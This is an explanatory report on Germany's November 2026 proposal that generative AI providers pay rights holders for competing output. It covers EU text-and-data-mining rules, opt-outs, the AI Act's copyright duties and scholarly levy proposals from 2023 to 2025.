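# Germany's November 2026 proposal that AI providers pay rights holders for generative AI output in the EU

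## The proposal in brief and the copyright terms behind it

In November 2026 the German government proposed that companies offering generative AI in the European Union pay when their systems produce texts, music or videos that compete with human works. The proposal is part of its position for a European Commission consultation on copyright. The news agency dpa obtained the position paper and reported on it on 27 November, and Der Aktionär's *Bundesregierung will KI-Anbieter zur Kasse bitten* (2026) reproduces that report. Collecting societies, which gather fees on behalf of many authors and publishers, would pass the money to rights holders who let AI developers train on their works free of charge. Rights holders who object would continue to negotiate licences themselves. The government had not published the paper when KIberblick's *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output* (2026), an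 article on a German AI news site, described its terms on 28 November, so the public knows them only from press reports.

A rights holder is anyone who holds the copyright in a work or a right related to it, such as an author, performer, publisher or producer. A provider is a company that offers a generative AI model or service on the EU market.

### Training and output

A generative model produces text, images, music or video in response to a request. *Stellungnahme* (2026), a statement by Katharina de la Durantaye for the culture committee of the German parliament, describes how such a model is made and how copyright law treats each step. De la Durantaye is a law professor at Humboldt University in Berlin.

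A developer first gathers a very large collection of material, much of it under copyright. Training software runs this material through the model. For a text model, the software compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, which are numbers, to bring the prediction closer to the right answer. After enough repetitions, the parameters reflect how words are used together. In de la Durantaye's example, a trained model can calculate that "green" follows "The tree is" more often than "purple" does, and that the German word *Bank* means a bench in one sentence and a financial institution in another. The model does not keep the training works as text or image files. When a user types a request, the model uses its parameters to calculate which words are likely to follow, and builds an answer, called the output, from them.

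Copyright covers certain acts, including copying a work, adapting it and making it available to the public. It does not cover every benefit someone draws from a work, so reading a novel and learning from it are not restricted. Copyright therefore treats training and output as separate events, and a lawyer has to ask whether each involves a covered act.

Training an AI model involves acts that copyright covers. The computer has to copy the works into its working memory at least briefly, and developers usually store them for longer outside the model, where they sort and alter them. Generating output involves no such act as long as the output neither reproduces nor adapts protected material, de la Durantaye explained. A generated song that repeats the melody of a hit may infringe the composer's rights, but one that only imitates its style does not, because copyright doesn't protect style.

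She saw the commercial danger in that second kind of song. Authors, she argued, have less to fear from a machine that repeats their works than from the mass of output that resembles those works in style and can replace them. She called it a paradox that the step raising the fewest legal problems carries the greatest economic risk. Her argument rests on the structure of copyright law and includes no figures on lost income, so the size of the loss is a separate, empirical question.

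The two events are not always clearly separate. Sometimes a model stores a work so closely that it reproduces the work in its output. Lawyers and engineers call this memorisation. The output then contains a copy, and the model itself may contain one too.

Memorisation also matters for proof. Someone who sues over training has to show that the developer used the work, and according to KIberblick this mostly succeeds only when the work is recognisable in the output. Rights holders therefore have their best legal claim over training, which they cannot observe, and usually have no claim over the output they can see. The German proposal ties payment to the generation of output. Stefanie Hubig, the federal justice minister, had sketched the idea in a speech on 9 November, saying that payment should be due "regardless of whether works are recognisable in the output". Payment triggered by generating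 content is called output-based remuneration.

The choice of stage also determines who pays. Different companies may assemble a dataset, train a general-purpose model on it and turn that model into a product. De la Durantaye pointed out that general-purpose models do not directly replace human works, and that many products built on them, such as medical diagnostic tools, do not compete with authors. A charge on training would fall on the makers of both diagnostic tools and song generators, while a charge on competing output would, in principle, fall only on the makers of song generators. GEMA (2026), the German collecting society for music, told the same parliamentary committee that the law has to cover both training and the later use of generated content.

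### Exclusive rights, exceptions and remuneration claims

Copyright law has several ways of settling who may use a work and who gets paid for it. The most common is the exclusive right, which lets its holder forbid a use and therefore license it at a negotiated price. For example, a cinema that wants to show a new film needs a licence from the distributor. Because the distributor can refuse, it can negotiate for a share of the box office or restrict the showing to certain weeks.

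Large music companies already use this power against AI companies. Schwarzkopp (2026), in *Bundesregierung will Suno & Co für generierte Musik zur Kasse bitten*, named Warner Music and Universal Music as examples of rights holders that have negotiated their own agreements with AI providers. A licence is worth more when the developer cannot easily do without the work. De la Durantaye observed that a single work matters little in the huge datasets used for general-purpose models, but much more in the small, specialised datasets that developers use to build particular products. A licensing market has developed for those specialised datasets, mostly between large AI companies and large publishers or labels, and smaller rights holders mostly get nothing from it.

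An exception removes the rights holder's power to refuse a particular use. The quotation exception, for example, lets a reviewer print a few lines of a published poem to discuss them, if the extract is no longer than the purpose requires and the reviewer names the source. The poet cannot forbid this and is not paid for it. The EU's 2019 text-and-data-mining exception allows people to copy works for automated analysis, but rights holders can opt out of the part that covers commercial use.

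Some copyright exceptions give rights holders a remuneration claim, which is a right to be paid for a use they cannot forbid. The standard German example is the charge on copiers. The law allows people to make certain copies for private use. Authors could not monitor every photocopier, and few people would accept it if they tried. So the law makes the manufacturers and importers of the machines pay, and they pass the cost on to buyers. Authors and publishers receive a share, although nobody knows exactly which pages people copied.

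Whether a rights holder benefits more from a licence or a claim to payment depends partly on bargaining power. A record label with a famous catalogue can expect to earn more by licensing its exclusive rights than from a standard rate. A translator with four books will probably never hear from an AI company, so a claim that pays automatically is worth more to her than an exclusive right she cannot license. *Wege zur KI-Grundvergütung für Kreative* (Senftleben, 2026) compares the current trend towards individual licences with the possible advantages of collective payment, two approaches that have competed throughout the debate on AI.

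The German proposal combines a right to object with a claim to payment. Schwarzkopp described the payment as a new remuneration claim, but it differs from the copier model in two ways. The law allows private copying without authors' consent, so a claim to payment is all they have. Under the German proposal, rights holders could still object to training, and they would get a share of the money only if they did not object.

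The second and deeper difference is that the copier charge compensates for copying, which copyright covers, while output-based remuneration would be due for producing new content, which on de la Durantaye's analysis often involves no act covered by copyright. The copier charge therefore shows that a flat payment without individual proof can work, but supporters of output-based remuneration need a different legal reason for charging output.

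### Collecting societies

A collecting society manages rights for many rights holders. It charges users published rates and divides the income among its members and others entitled to it. GEMA does this for composers, lyricists and music publishers, and VG Wort does it for authors and publishers of texts. A café that plays recorded music pays GEMA and does not have to find the composer of each song.

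Such a body is nearly indispensable for remuneration claims, because thousands of authors cannot each bill every maker of copiers. German law therefore leaves enforcement of the copier charge to the societies, which cover their costs by keeping part of what they collect. KIberblick noted that the German proposal would give GEMA and VG Wort a new and possibly large source of income to administer, and that both had called for payment on output before the government did. Their support is evidence of what the sector wants, but both have a financial interest in the proposal.

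### Why the place of an act matters

Copyright is territorial, meaning that each country's law applies only to acts within that country. International treaties oblige states to protect foreign authors but leave national laws in place, so protection for the same book can differ between countries. George Orwell died in 1950, and anyone in Germany has been free to print the English text of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* since 2021, but the novel stays under copyright in the United States until the end of 2044. EU directives have brought the member states' copyright laws closer together without merging them.

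With generative AI, the two events can easily fall under different laws. A developer may copy millions of works in an American data centre and then sell the service to users in Munich. US law decides whether the copying was lawful, and its fair use doctrine lets courts permit some unlicensed copying. Hubig cited GEMA's case against Suno, an AI music service. In her account, as relayed by KIberblick, the Munich regional court applied US law to training done in the United States. A European rule that covered only training would then miss developers who train elsewhere.

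Hubig answered that EU law governs generation in the EU, wherever the model was trained. This is the main legal attraction of tying payment to output. The payment rule still has to define where generation takes place, since the server may be in Virginia and the user in Munich. A rule based on the user's location would reach nearly every service that Europeans use, while a provider could escape one based on the server's location by moving its computers.

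The German proposal's second way around the problem is to require providers that offer models in the EU to show that they comply with EU copyright law, regardless of where they trained the models. Having the authority to charge a foreign company does not guarantee that it will pay. Unternehmen-Heute's *Urheberrecht*, a dispatch by the news agency dts of 27 November 2026, reports that a justice ministry spokesman left open how the government would enforce its plans against Chinese providers in particular, and referred to the coming consultations at EU level.

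### How an EU rule is made

Germany can suggest a rule for the whole EU, but with few exceptions, only the Commission can formally propose EU legislation. Before doing so, the Commission normally publishes a short outline of the problem, invites comments from governments, companies, associations and private citizens, and studies the likely effects of the options. The comments are not binding, and a government's comments have no more formal force than anyone else's.

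On 13 May 2026, the Commission opened a call for evidence on copyright. *European Commission Paves the Way for a New Reform of European Copyright Law*, a notice by OPI, the Greek copyright organisation, gives the planned law's working title as "Directive enhancing the copyright environment for European creativity and innovation". In the call, the Commission also asked how well the existing 2019 directive works in practice (European Commission, *Commission seeks views for the review of EU copyright rules*, 2026). A further request for feedback, on how technology affects copyright, ran until 3 November, according to forschungsdaten.info's *Europäische Kommission*.

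The next stage is the Commission's proposal, a full draft of the law. KIberblick reported that the Commission has scheduled a legislative package touching on copyright for the second quarter of 2027 in its work programme. Whether the package will contain any version of the German proposal is still open.

The draft then goes to the elected European Parliament and to the Council, which is made up of national ministers. Both can amend it, and it becomes law only when both approve the same text. Their negotiators usually settle their differences in closed meetings with the Commission, known as trilogues. The Council decides on copyright by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Germany, the most populous member state, can neither pass nor block a proposal alone.

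Member states must also write a directive into their own laws after it is adopted, because it sets a result they must achieve but leaves the necessary provisions to them. The Commission proposed the 2019 copyright directive in September 2016, Parliament and Council had adopted it by April 2019, and member states had until June 2021 to implement it. At the same pace, a directive proposed in the second quarter of 2027 would take effect in national law around the beginning of 2032.

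## The EU text-and-data-mining rules and their missing payment

The EU adopted its rules on text and data mining in April 2019, more than three years before the release of ChatGPT. They are part of *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), the copyright directive that the Commission is now reviewing. Text and data mining means using software to analyse digital text, sound, images or data for information such as patterns, trends and correlations. A medical researcher might use a program to search 100,000 journal articles for mentions of a certain gene alongside a certain disease. The program has to copy the articles first, which requires the publisher's permission unless an exception applies. Before 2019, a subscription contract could bar a university from mining a journal it had paid for.

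### Two exceptions

The directive requires member states to provide two exceptions. Article 3 covers mining for scientific research, and Article 4 covers mining for any purpose. Germany put them into sections 60d and 44b of its Copyright Act in 2021. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, publishes an English translation of the German provisions.

| | Article 3 (section 60d) | Article 4 (section 44b) |
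|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations, libraries, museums and archives; in Germany also individual non-commercial researchers | Anyone, including companies |
| Purpose | Scientific research | Any text and data mining |
| How long copies may stay | As long as the research, or checking its results, requires, in secure storage | As long as the mining requires |
| Can the rights holder opt out? | No | Yes |
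| Contract terms that forbid mining | Unenforceable | Enforceable |
| Payment | None | None |

A research organisation must either be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research or have a public-interest mission that the state recognises. It may work with private partners, but it can't use the research exception if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to the results. An AI company therefore can't avoid rights holders' opt-outs by setting up an institute that works only for the company.

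Both exceptions require lawful access to the works, which can come from an open-access licence, a subscription or free availability on the internet. Someone who bypasses a paywall does not have lawful access. Neither article expressly addresses pirated copies that anyone can open.

The exceptions permit copying works and extracting material from databases, but they do not permit a chatbot to repeat a protected text in its output. In the reasons for its 2021 bill, published as Bundestag *Drucksache 19/27426*, the German government also said that collecting works solely to build a parallel digital archive is not mining.

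### Why there is no payment

In recital 17, one of the numbered explanations that precede the directive's articles, the EU legislators wrote that member states should not provide for compensation for research mining. They expected any harm to rights holders to be minimal because only bodies doing scientific research benefit.

Germany had allowed mining for research since 2018 but required payment for it. The 2021 reform removed that requirement, according to Hochschule Kaiserslautern's summary of the new law (2021). Library associations supported the removal. VG Wort and VG Bild-Kunst, the collecting society for visual artists, disputed that the harm to rights holders was minimal. The German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, recorded both positions in *Anpassung des Urheberrechts an die Erfordernisse des digitalen Binnenmarktes* (2021).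 It also described a disagreement between two legal scholars over whether recital 17 binds member states. Gerald Spindler read the recital's "should" as advice, which would have left Germany free to keep the payment. Malte Stieper objected that EU recitals use the same wording for binding requirements.

The reasoning in recital 17 does not fit Article 4, which also benefits companies. Article 4 has no rule on payment, and the German government gave three reasons for not adding one to section 44b.

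The first obstacle the government saw was that Article 4 does not expressly let member states provide for compensation, whereas Article 5, on teaching, does. If the government was right, Germany would need a change in EU law before it could require payment for commercial mining.

The government's second reason was that requiring payment would remove the legal certainty that the EU intended Article 4 to give companies. Some mining produces only fleeting copies, which German law allows free of charge under a separate rule. If companies had to pay for longer-lasting copies, they would have to work out which kind their software made.

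Finally, rights holders had warned that they would lose licence income, and the government answered that they could forbid the use by opting out and then sell permission for it. It added that nobody could reliably predict the effect on their income. The government's answer assumes that an opt-out works and that someone then buys a licence.

### How an opt-out works

Under section 44b, an opt-out for works available online is valid only if it is machine-readable. For other works, a contract or a simple declaration can be enough.

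The most familiar tool is robots.txt, a text file on a website that lists automated visitors, called crawlers, and the pages they should not visit. A newspaper can use it to block GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, while allowing Google's search crawler. A rights holder can also put the reservation in metadata, which is information embedded in a web page or file, or in a website's terms of use. Recital 18 lists both as machine-readable means.

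Robots.txt applies to a website rather than to a copyrighted work, so a novelist who blocks crawlers from her own site has no control over a bookshop or pirate site that hosts the same chapter. The file is also only a request, which a crawler can ignore. If the operator uses it to block all crawlers, the site may drop out of search engines too. The German government saw this danger and wrote that an opt-out from mining must not lead to worse treatment in search results without an objective reason. Metadata in an image file travels with the picture unless a platform strips it out during upload.

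It is also unclear who may or must declare the opt-out when an author, a publisher and an online shop all help distribute the same book. The Deutscher Kulturrat's *Stellungnahme des Deutschen Kulturrats zu urheberrechtlichen Fragen im Zusammenhang mit Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025), a position paper by the umbrella body of Germany's cultural associations, lists this question as unresolved, along with how one party's declaration affects the others. According to the paper, no technical standard had become established by January 2025.

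### What counts as machine-readable

The German government explained that opt-outs must be machine-readable because mining is automatic, so software has to be able to process them automatically too. A reservation in a site's terms of use or legal notice counts if it is machine-readable there. This left open whether an ordinary sentence such as "We reserve all rights to text and data mining" is enough.

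German judges have disagreed about whether a reservation of rights written in plain language counts as machine-readable. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit association that had downloaded one of his pictures in 2021 while building a dataset for AI training. The picture came from a stock photo agency whose terms of use contained such a reservation. In 2024, the Hamburg regional court suggested that the reservation could be machine-readable because large language models can process ordinary text, according to Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*.

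The appeal court took a stricter view in December 2025. The law firm Freshfields' *AI training copyright part 2 text and data mining under court scrutiny* reports that the court required machines to be able to both perceive and interpret the declaration, and found that Kneschke had not shown this was possible for plain language in 2021. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* points out that this standard changes with technology. A plain-language declaration that was ineffective against copying in 2021 could therefore be effective against copying today.

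### Checking compliance, and copies already made

The burden of proof formally favours rights holders. The German government wrote that whoever copies a work for mining has to prove that there was no opt-out. According to heise online's *AI Training*, the Hamburg appeal court held that the user has to prove compliance, while the rights holder is responsible for making the opt-out machine-readable.

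These rules help only someone who already has grounds to accuse a particular developer, and training is hard to observe from outside. The Deutscher Kulturrat thought that most rights holders could hardly monitor or enforce opt-outs and feared that large AI providers would disregard them, but it gave no figures on how often this happens.

In the German government's view, an opt-out also takes effect only from the moment the rights holder declares it. A developer that lawfully copied an article before then may keep the copy for as long as the mining requires, and section 44b does not require it to retrain a model. OpenAI published instructions for blocking GPTBot in August 2023, about nine months after it released ChatGPT. A newspaper that followed them the same day could keep that crawler away from its later articles, but could not withdraw any that OpenAI had already collected.

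The Kulturrat argued that no exception covered training before the directive was adopted in 2019, and that developers had probably infringed copyright on a large scale. That argument could support claims for damages, but each claimant would again have to show that a developer had used their work.

### Does the exception cover generative AI?

Opt-outs matter for generative AI only if training counts as text and data mining. If it does not, developers need licences for the protected works they copy in the EU, whether or not the rights holders have opted out.

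Supporters of the exception point to its definition, which covers any automated technique for analysing digital material to gain information. Training software does extract patterns and correlations from text, and Article 4 sets no limit on what the miner does with the results. Commercial AI was also a foreseen use when Germany implemented the directive. Hochschule Kaiserslautern's 2021 summary gives training AI for commercial applications as its example of mining that section 44b would allow without payment.

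The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, strengthened this reading. It requires providers of general-purpose models to respect opt-outs under Article 4 of the copyright directive, which would make little sense if Article 4 did not apply to training. De la Durantaye concluded that the EU legislator considers that the exceptions apply to generative AI under certain conditions. The Hamburg appeal court ruled on the making of a dataset and left open whether the later training of generative models meets the definition of text and data mining, as Technology's Legal Edge's *Robert Kneschke v LAION judgment of 10 December 2025* (2025) notes. *LAION Round 2* (2025), by the digital policy think tank Open Future, therefore overstates the ruling when it says that courts in the EU had consistently treated AI training as mining by December 2025.

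Opponents argue that ordinary mining extracts information from works, while generative training also uses the way authors express it, including their choice and order of words. The law professor Tim Dornis and the computer scientist Sebastian Stober made this case in a 2024 study for Initiative Urheberrecht, an alliance of German authors' and performers' associations. Copyright protects that expression but not the information. A program that looks for links between genes and diseases does not need an article's style, but a model that has to write articles does.

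A further objection rests on the three-step test, a general limit on copyright exceptions that the directive applies to both mining exceptions. An exception may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work and must not unreasonably prejudice the rights holder's legitimate interests. If models trained on novels produce books that displace those novels, opponents can argue that the exception fails the second and third steps. The Deutscher Kulturrat, whose members disagree about the exception's scope, wrote that the test would have to be re-examined if opt-outs proved meaningless or unenforceable in practice.

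The wording of the text-and-data-mining exception favours those who say it covers generative training, and the AI Act makes a complete exclusion of such training hard to defend. The objection based on the three-step test is more serious because it depends on the market, which has changed since 2019. The answer could also differ by stage. In a case about song lyrics, the Munich regional court treated building the dataset, training the model and using it as separate phases, according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*.

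The dispute may matter less as more rights holders opt out. In a January 2026 essay, *Gesetzliche Regelungsansätze bei KI-Nutzungen urheberrechtlich geschützter Werke*, Robert Staats asked why any rights holder would not opt out, since an exception without payment brings them only disadvantages. GEMA has already opted out for its entire repertoire. Staats, a managing board member of VG Wort who was writing in a personal capacity, expected the exception to eventually cover few valuable works. He wanted legislators to declare that it does not apply to AI training, so that developers would need licences from the start. He also opposed a proposed EU register of opt-outs, because the exception would become less useful the better the register worked.

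Other scholars whom Staats cited also expect opt-outs to leave the exception without practical effect, but they would abolish the opt-out instead. Pukas would replace it with a statutory claim to payment for AI training, while Hofmann would remove it without requiring payment.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act leaves the two exceptions unchanged and places duties on providers of general-purpose models. Under Article 53(1)(c), a provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs with state-of-the-art technology. Under Article 53(1)(d), it must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content.

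Under Recital 106, the first duty should apply to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, regardless of where the copying took place. A company that trains a model in Virginia and sells it in Munich would have to respect European opt-outs during training, even if US law allowed the copying. EU legislators wanted to stop providers from gaining an advantage by training where copyright rules are weaker. But a recital helps interpret the articles and creates no duty of its own, and lawyers dispute whether the EU can apply its rules to training abroad.

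In July 2025 the Commission published a template for the training-data summary. Providers have to describe their main data sources and name large public datasets. For material collected from the web, they must list the top 10 percent of domains by the amount of content taken, with a lower requirement for small companies. A large newspaper may find its domain on the list, but the list does not name individual books and may leave out a poet's small website.

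Staats argued that this was too little and that providers could do better. He pointed to the US settlement that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reached with book authors, which included a database where people could look up individual works.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from July 2025, turns the copyright policy into more specific commitments. Providers that sign its copyright chapter undertake to:

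- follow robots.txt and other widely used machine-readable opt-outs when they crawl the web
- leave paywalls and similar technical barriers intact, and keep their crawlers off websites that courts or authorities have identified as persistent pirates
- take measures to reduce the risk that their models reproduce protected works in output
- name a contact to whom rights holders can complain

The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Mistral signed it in 2025, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A provider can use the code to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act, but signing does not prove that it has complied with copyright law.

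The duties bind signatories and non-signatories alike. They have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

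Any fines go to the public budget, and the AI Act gives rights holders no right to payment. The Commission's AI Office is not supposed to check training data work by work. A photographer who suspects that a developer ignored her opt-out can complain to the company or alert the AI Office, but she still has to sue under copyright law to get money.

### Refusal or unpaid use

Under Article 4, developers can use a rights holder's works free of charge unless she opts out. If she does, they need a licence to use her works, but none of them has to buy one. De la Durantaye described the opt-out as the instrument meant to create a licensing market, but smaller rights holders who are left out of that market earn nothing by opting out.

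Under Article 4, rights holders who allow text and data mining can be paid for it only through a contract. In 2021 the German government considered that acceptable, partly because rights holders could opt out. Its 2026 proposal would require AI providers to pay rights holders who do not opt out.

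## How scholars and collecting societies came to propose payment for output, 2023 to 2025

In June 2023, about half a year after the release of ChatGPT, Martin Senftleben, a professor of intellectual property law at the University of Amsterdam, suggested paying authors through a general levy on providers of generative AI, tied to their systems' output. The levy would not rely on individual licences. In *Generative AI and Author Remuneration*, he accepted that the opt-out could serve as the basis for payments for training, but he preferred the levy because of the legal and practical difficulties of that approach.

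In the journal version of November 2023, he expected authors to lose income in fields from journalism to music, because generative AI produces similar content faster and more cheaply. He proposed the levy to give part of that income back.

### Senftleben's levy on output

Senftleben (2025), in *Win-Win*, adapted an EU rule on radio broadcasts to generative AI. Under the radio rule, performers and the record producer cannot forbid a station from playing a commercially released record, but the station must pay a single fee, which they share. In Senftleben's draft, the provider of a generative AI system pays if the system's output could substitute for a work made by a human author.

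He proposed counting output as a possible substitute if it would be original enough for copyright protection had a person made it. A generated ballad would normally pass this test, unlike a list of opening hours. Because the levy is a lump sum, it would be enough to find that a system can produce such content, without examining every song or text. This works well for a song generator, but a general chatbot writes both poems and spreadsheet formulas, so whoever sets the rate would still have to estimate how much of its output counts.

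The test does not depend on whether the output resembles any particular work. Output that copies protected parts of a novel would remain illegal, and the novelist could still sue. Senftleben explained in his later German paper that the levy is for output that takes only general ideas, concepts or style from human works.

He gave six reasons for paying authors. The one most closely related to what triggers the levy is fairness. He argued that AI systems can imitate human creativity only because they have analysed human works, so authors supply the material for a product that then takes their customers. He added that human art criticises society and starts new artistic movements, which he thought a machine recombining old works could not do. His other reasons were that authors who lose their jobs need support, that people should keep seeing other people make art, and that AI developers need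 new human works to train on.

These reasons lead to different uses of the money. Fairness supports paying authors in the fields that developers drew on, while the concern for new movements supports grants for experimental projects, whoever supplied the training data. In 2023 Senftleben wanted collecting societies to put the money into social and cultural funds that improve authors' living and working conditions. He relied on a 2013 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about an Austrian law that required a collecting society to give half of its income from the private copying levy to social and cultural institutions. The court accepted this requirement, provided that the institutions actually benefit the people entitled to the levy and do not discriminate against foreigners.

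Pamela Samuelson, an American copyright scholar, objected to collective payment schemes for AI, arguing that they would have to deal with billions of works, spend much of their income on administration and leave each author with little. Senftleben replied that a lump-sum scheme does not try to value each work. Collecting societies could divide the money by type of work and genre, for example according to what users ask for in their prompts, and add it to payments they already make. This would reduce the administrative work but would not make the individual payments larger. To address that problem, he again pointed to the funds, which can spend a large sum on a few projects.

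The levy was also meant to make AI content more expensive. Providers could no longer offer their tools free of charge unless they paid the levy themselves. Senftleben wrote that legislators could in theory set the levy high enough to cancel out AI's lower production costs. That might require a far higher levy than financing grants alone, so supporters of the model could agree on its design and still disagree widely about the rate.

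### From a levy to a basic payment

On 14 November 2025, Senftleben presented a more developed version of his model at a symposium of the Institut für Urheber- und Medienrecht, a copyright and media law institute in Munich. He called it an output-based "basic income" in *Das outputbasierte KI-Grundeinkommen* (Senftleben, 2025). Licence income depends on whether a developer currently wants training data, whereas under his model every prompt would generate income, even in a year when nobody trained a new model.

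In the published paper, he explains why he did not trust licences to get authors paid. Negotiating with many small rights holders costs a developer more than their works are worth to it. Even when a publisher signs a deal, its authors may get nothing, for instance because they sold their rights for a one-off fee. The publisher could also call the deal a "data supply agreement" and dispute that it owes authors their share of licence income. Authors have statutory claims to fair pay, but many don't enforce them because they fear that producers will blacklist them as difficult.

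He also did not expect voluntary licensing through collecting societies to solve this. A society holds rights but often has no copies of the works, while a publisher can hand over the files as soon as the contract is signed. He therefore wanted the law to require payment from providers, and possibly users, through a claim that only a collecting society could enforce.

The proposed recipients changed over time. In the *Win-Win* draft, the money would go to social and cultural funds. In the symposium slides, at least part of it would go directly to creators. In the published paper, collecting societies would distribute it among authors and other rights holders.

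Senftleben found the legal basis harder than the distribution. He offered three grounds for charging for output that takes only ideas and style:

- **A paying public domain.** Living authors and performers look after the common stock of ideas and styles and add to it. As a community, they would have a right to payment when AI systems exploit that stock.
- **The use of stored knowledge.** Training leaves a model with parameters derived from human works, and every prompt puts them to use again. A legislature could give authors a right to payment for this use, without a power to forbid it.
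- **The three-step test.** If AI output displaces human works, an exception for training may unreasonably prejudice rights holders' interests, and payment can reduce the harm to an acceptable level. The German Federal Court of Justice reasoned this way in 1999, in a case on a service that sent out copies of articles.

Senftleben thought a court could develop the claim from the three-step test even without a new statute. Under this argument, payment for output would be a condition of the exception that permits training.

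A payment for output could either be added to a licence requirement for training or replace it. Requiring both would bring authors the most money and burden the AI industry most. Replacing licences would permit all training and leave rights holders with the output payment as their only income from AI. In *Win-Win*, Senftleben favoured replacing them, because developers could then train on the full range of human culture instead of only the large catalogues that are easy to license. However, authors who object to AI on principle could no longer refuse to let their work be used for training.

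The German paper adds a compromise under which every author and rights holder who belongs to a collecting society would receive the basic payment unless they gave it up by a declaration to the society. A novelist with a good offer from an AI company could take the licence fee instead. One who wants nothing to do with AI could also opt out, and developers could then no longer train on her books. A novelist whose publisher licensed her books could compare her share of the fee with the basic payment she would otherwise have received, to see whether the publisher had got her a better deal.

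The German government's proposal of November 2026 has the same basic structure. Parts of the idea were older. Staats read Senftleben's 2023 article as already limiting the claim to rights holders who had not opted out. In the United States, Pasquale and Sun's *Consent and Compensation* (2024) proposed combining a right to object with a levy on AI providers, because they argued that rights holders who did not object still deserved compensation. Their levy was for owners whose works a provider uses without a licence, whereas Senftleben's is due for output, whichever works the provider used.

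### Drexl's share for authors

Josef Drexl, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich, spoke at the same symposium. Drexl (2025), in *KI-Nutzung und Kreative*, started from the idea that copyright suppresses imitation so that authors compete by creating new works. A crime writer may not copy a rival's novel, but she may write a different one that readers prefer. Generative AI mostly competes in this permitted way, by producing new content, but it can do so at a scale and price that drive human authors out of the market.

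Three days earlier, GEMA had won a case in Munich against OpenAI over memorised song lyrics. In Drexl's view, the ruling did not address the main problem. According to the Max Planck Society's *How journalism can survive in the age of AI*, he argued that memorisation leads to copies in relatively few cases and that developers try to prevent it anyway. Even a perfectly enforced ban on copying would therefore not affect competition from new output.

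Drexl set out what a fair solution would have to achieve:

- Payment is due for every use of AI, including uses whose output copies nothing.
- The law of the market where people use the AI applies, wherever the developer trained it.
- Developers get easier access to works.
- The money benefits authors rather than the "copyright industry".

His last demand separates him from much of the sector. Publishers and producers increasingly use AI themselves, at the expense of the people who write and compose for them. A licence fee paid to a publisher could finance the software that replaces its authors. He also required any solution to fit copyright law and the rules for collecting societies, and concluded that legislators would have to change both.

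Drexl then tested several familiar instruments against this list. Extended collective licences let a collecting society license non-members' works too, but they benefit whoever holds the rights, often a publisher. A training exception with a claim to payment would benefit authors, but would not guarantee that the law of the market applies. Tying the payment to the distribution of an AI system would achieve both, but Drexl argued that the payment would then no longer work as compensation for the freedom to use the works.

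He therefore stopped treating the money as payment for a use. He proposed a separate claim to a share of the revenue of commercial AI providers and operators, due whenever they make AI output possible in the country. He called this benefit sharing. EU copyright law already has examples, such as authors' share of what press publishers earn from their right over online uses. He would combine the claim with an exception allowing AI development, at least where the output does not reproduce works.

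Only authors, not publishers, would receive the money. Authors would be eligible even if no developer had ever used their works, because they face the same competition. heise online's *AI companies should pay a levy to the press and creatives* notes that such a flat charge is practical because it requires neither proof of use nor long negotiations. Collecting societies could distribute the money as a surcharge on their other payments to each author over the past five years. This costs little to administer but rewards established authors, since someone who has never received money from a society would get nothing. Drexl also wanted to let societies spend part of the money on training new authors.

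### Staats's new right over output

Robert Staats was part of the management of VG Wort, which would probably collect payments for texts, but his sketch, too, was a personal contribution to the debate. He presented it in *KI Regelungsansätze* (Staats, 2025) at a conference of Initiative Urheberrecht in Berlin on 10 November 2025, and the written version followed in January 2026.

Staats wanted to keep the link between AI output and the works used in training. He argued that a generated text exists because a developer trained the system on very many novels, even if nobody can recognise a particular novel in it. Some scholars think such output already counts as a use of the original works under current law. Karl Riesenhuber, for instance, regards it as a collective reproduction of them. Staats found good reasons for this view but did not consider it legally certain, so he proposed writing the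 link into the law.

Authors would first get a new exclusive right to exploit output that a system generates with the help of their works, whether or not those works remain recognisable. Because this right would be nearly impossible to enforce against countless users, the law would immediately add an exception. It would permit the use of output that keeps a sufficient distance from any particular work, provided that the provider had permission to train on the works. In return, authors and other rights holders would receive a flat payment through collecting societies.

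The payment would work much like the German charge on copiers. It would be due if developers can be expected to train on works of a certain kind, such as novels or press photographs, and rights holders would not have to show that a system had used their own works.

The condition about permission makes the model harder to apply than this suggests, because someone has to find out which works a provider trained on and whether it had licences for them before they can tell if the exception applies. Staats also wanted legislators to consider improving transparency, requiring developers to negotiate licences, and making it easier for rights holders to prove use. His payment for output would need at least some of these measures to work as he intended.

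He also chose a different payer, the operator of the AI system. The AI Act defines an operator as anyone who uses a system under their own authority for more than private purposes. The definition would cover an advertising agency that generates jingles but not someone who generates a birthday song at home. The rate could be a percentage of the operator's revenue from the output.

Staats saw two separate uses and no double payment, because operators would pay for output and providers would pay for training licences. De la Durantaye disagreed and wanted payment for output only where no paid licence existed. In her parliamentary statement of February 2026, she proposed a levy based on the revenue AI companies earn within the territory, and asked that its distribution take account of licence fees rights holders had already received.

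Staats also rejected the idea of reserving the money for social and cultural purposes. That had made sense for the "Goethe-Groschen", an older German proposal for a charge on works whose copyright has expired. But the authors whose works are used to train AI systems are often alive and still hold their rights, so he thought the money should go to the rights holders concerned.

### Paying for training instead

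Other scholars wanted to tie the payment to the copying. In October 2023, Christophe Geiger and Vincenzo Iaia of Luiss University in Rome proposed a statutory right to remuneration based on fundamental rights in *Generative AI, Digital Constitutionalism and Copyright*. They modelled it on private copying levies, the first of which Germany introduced in 1965.

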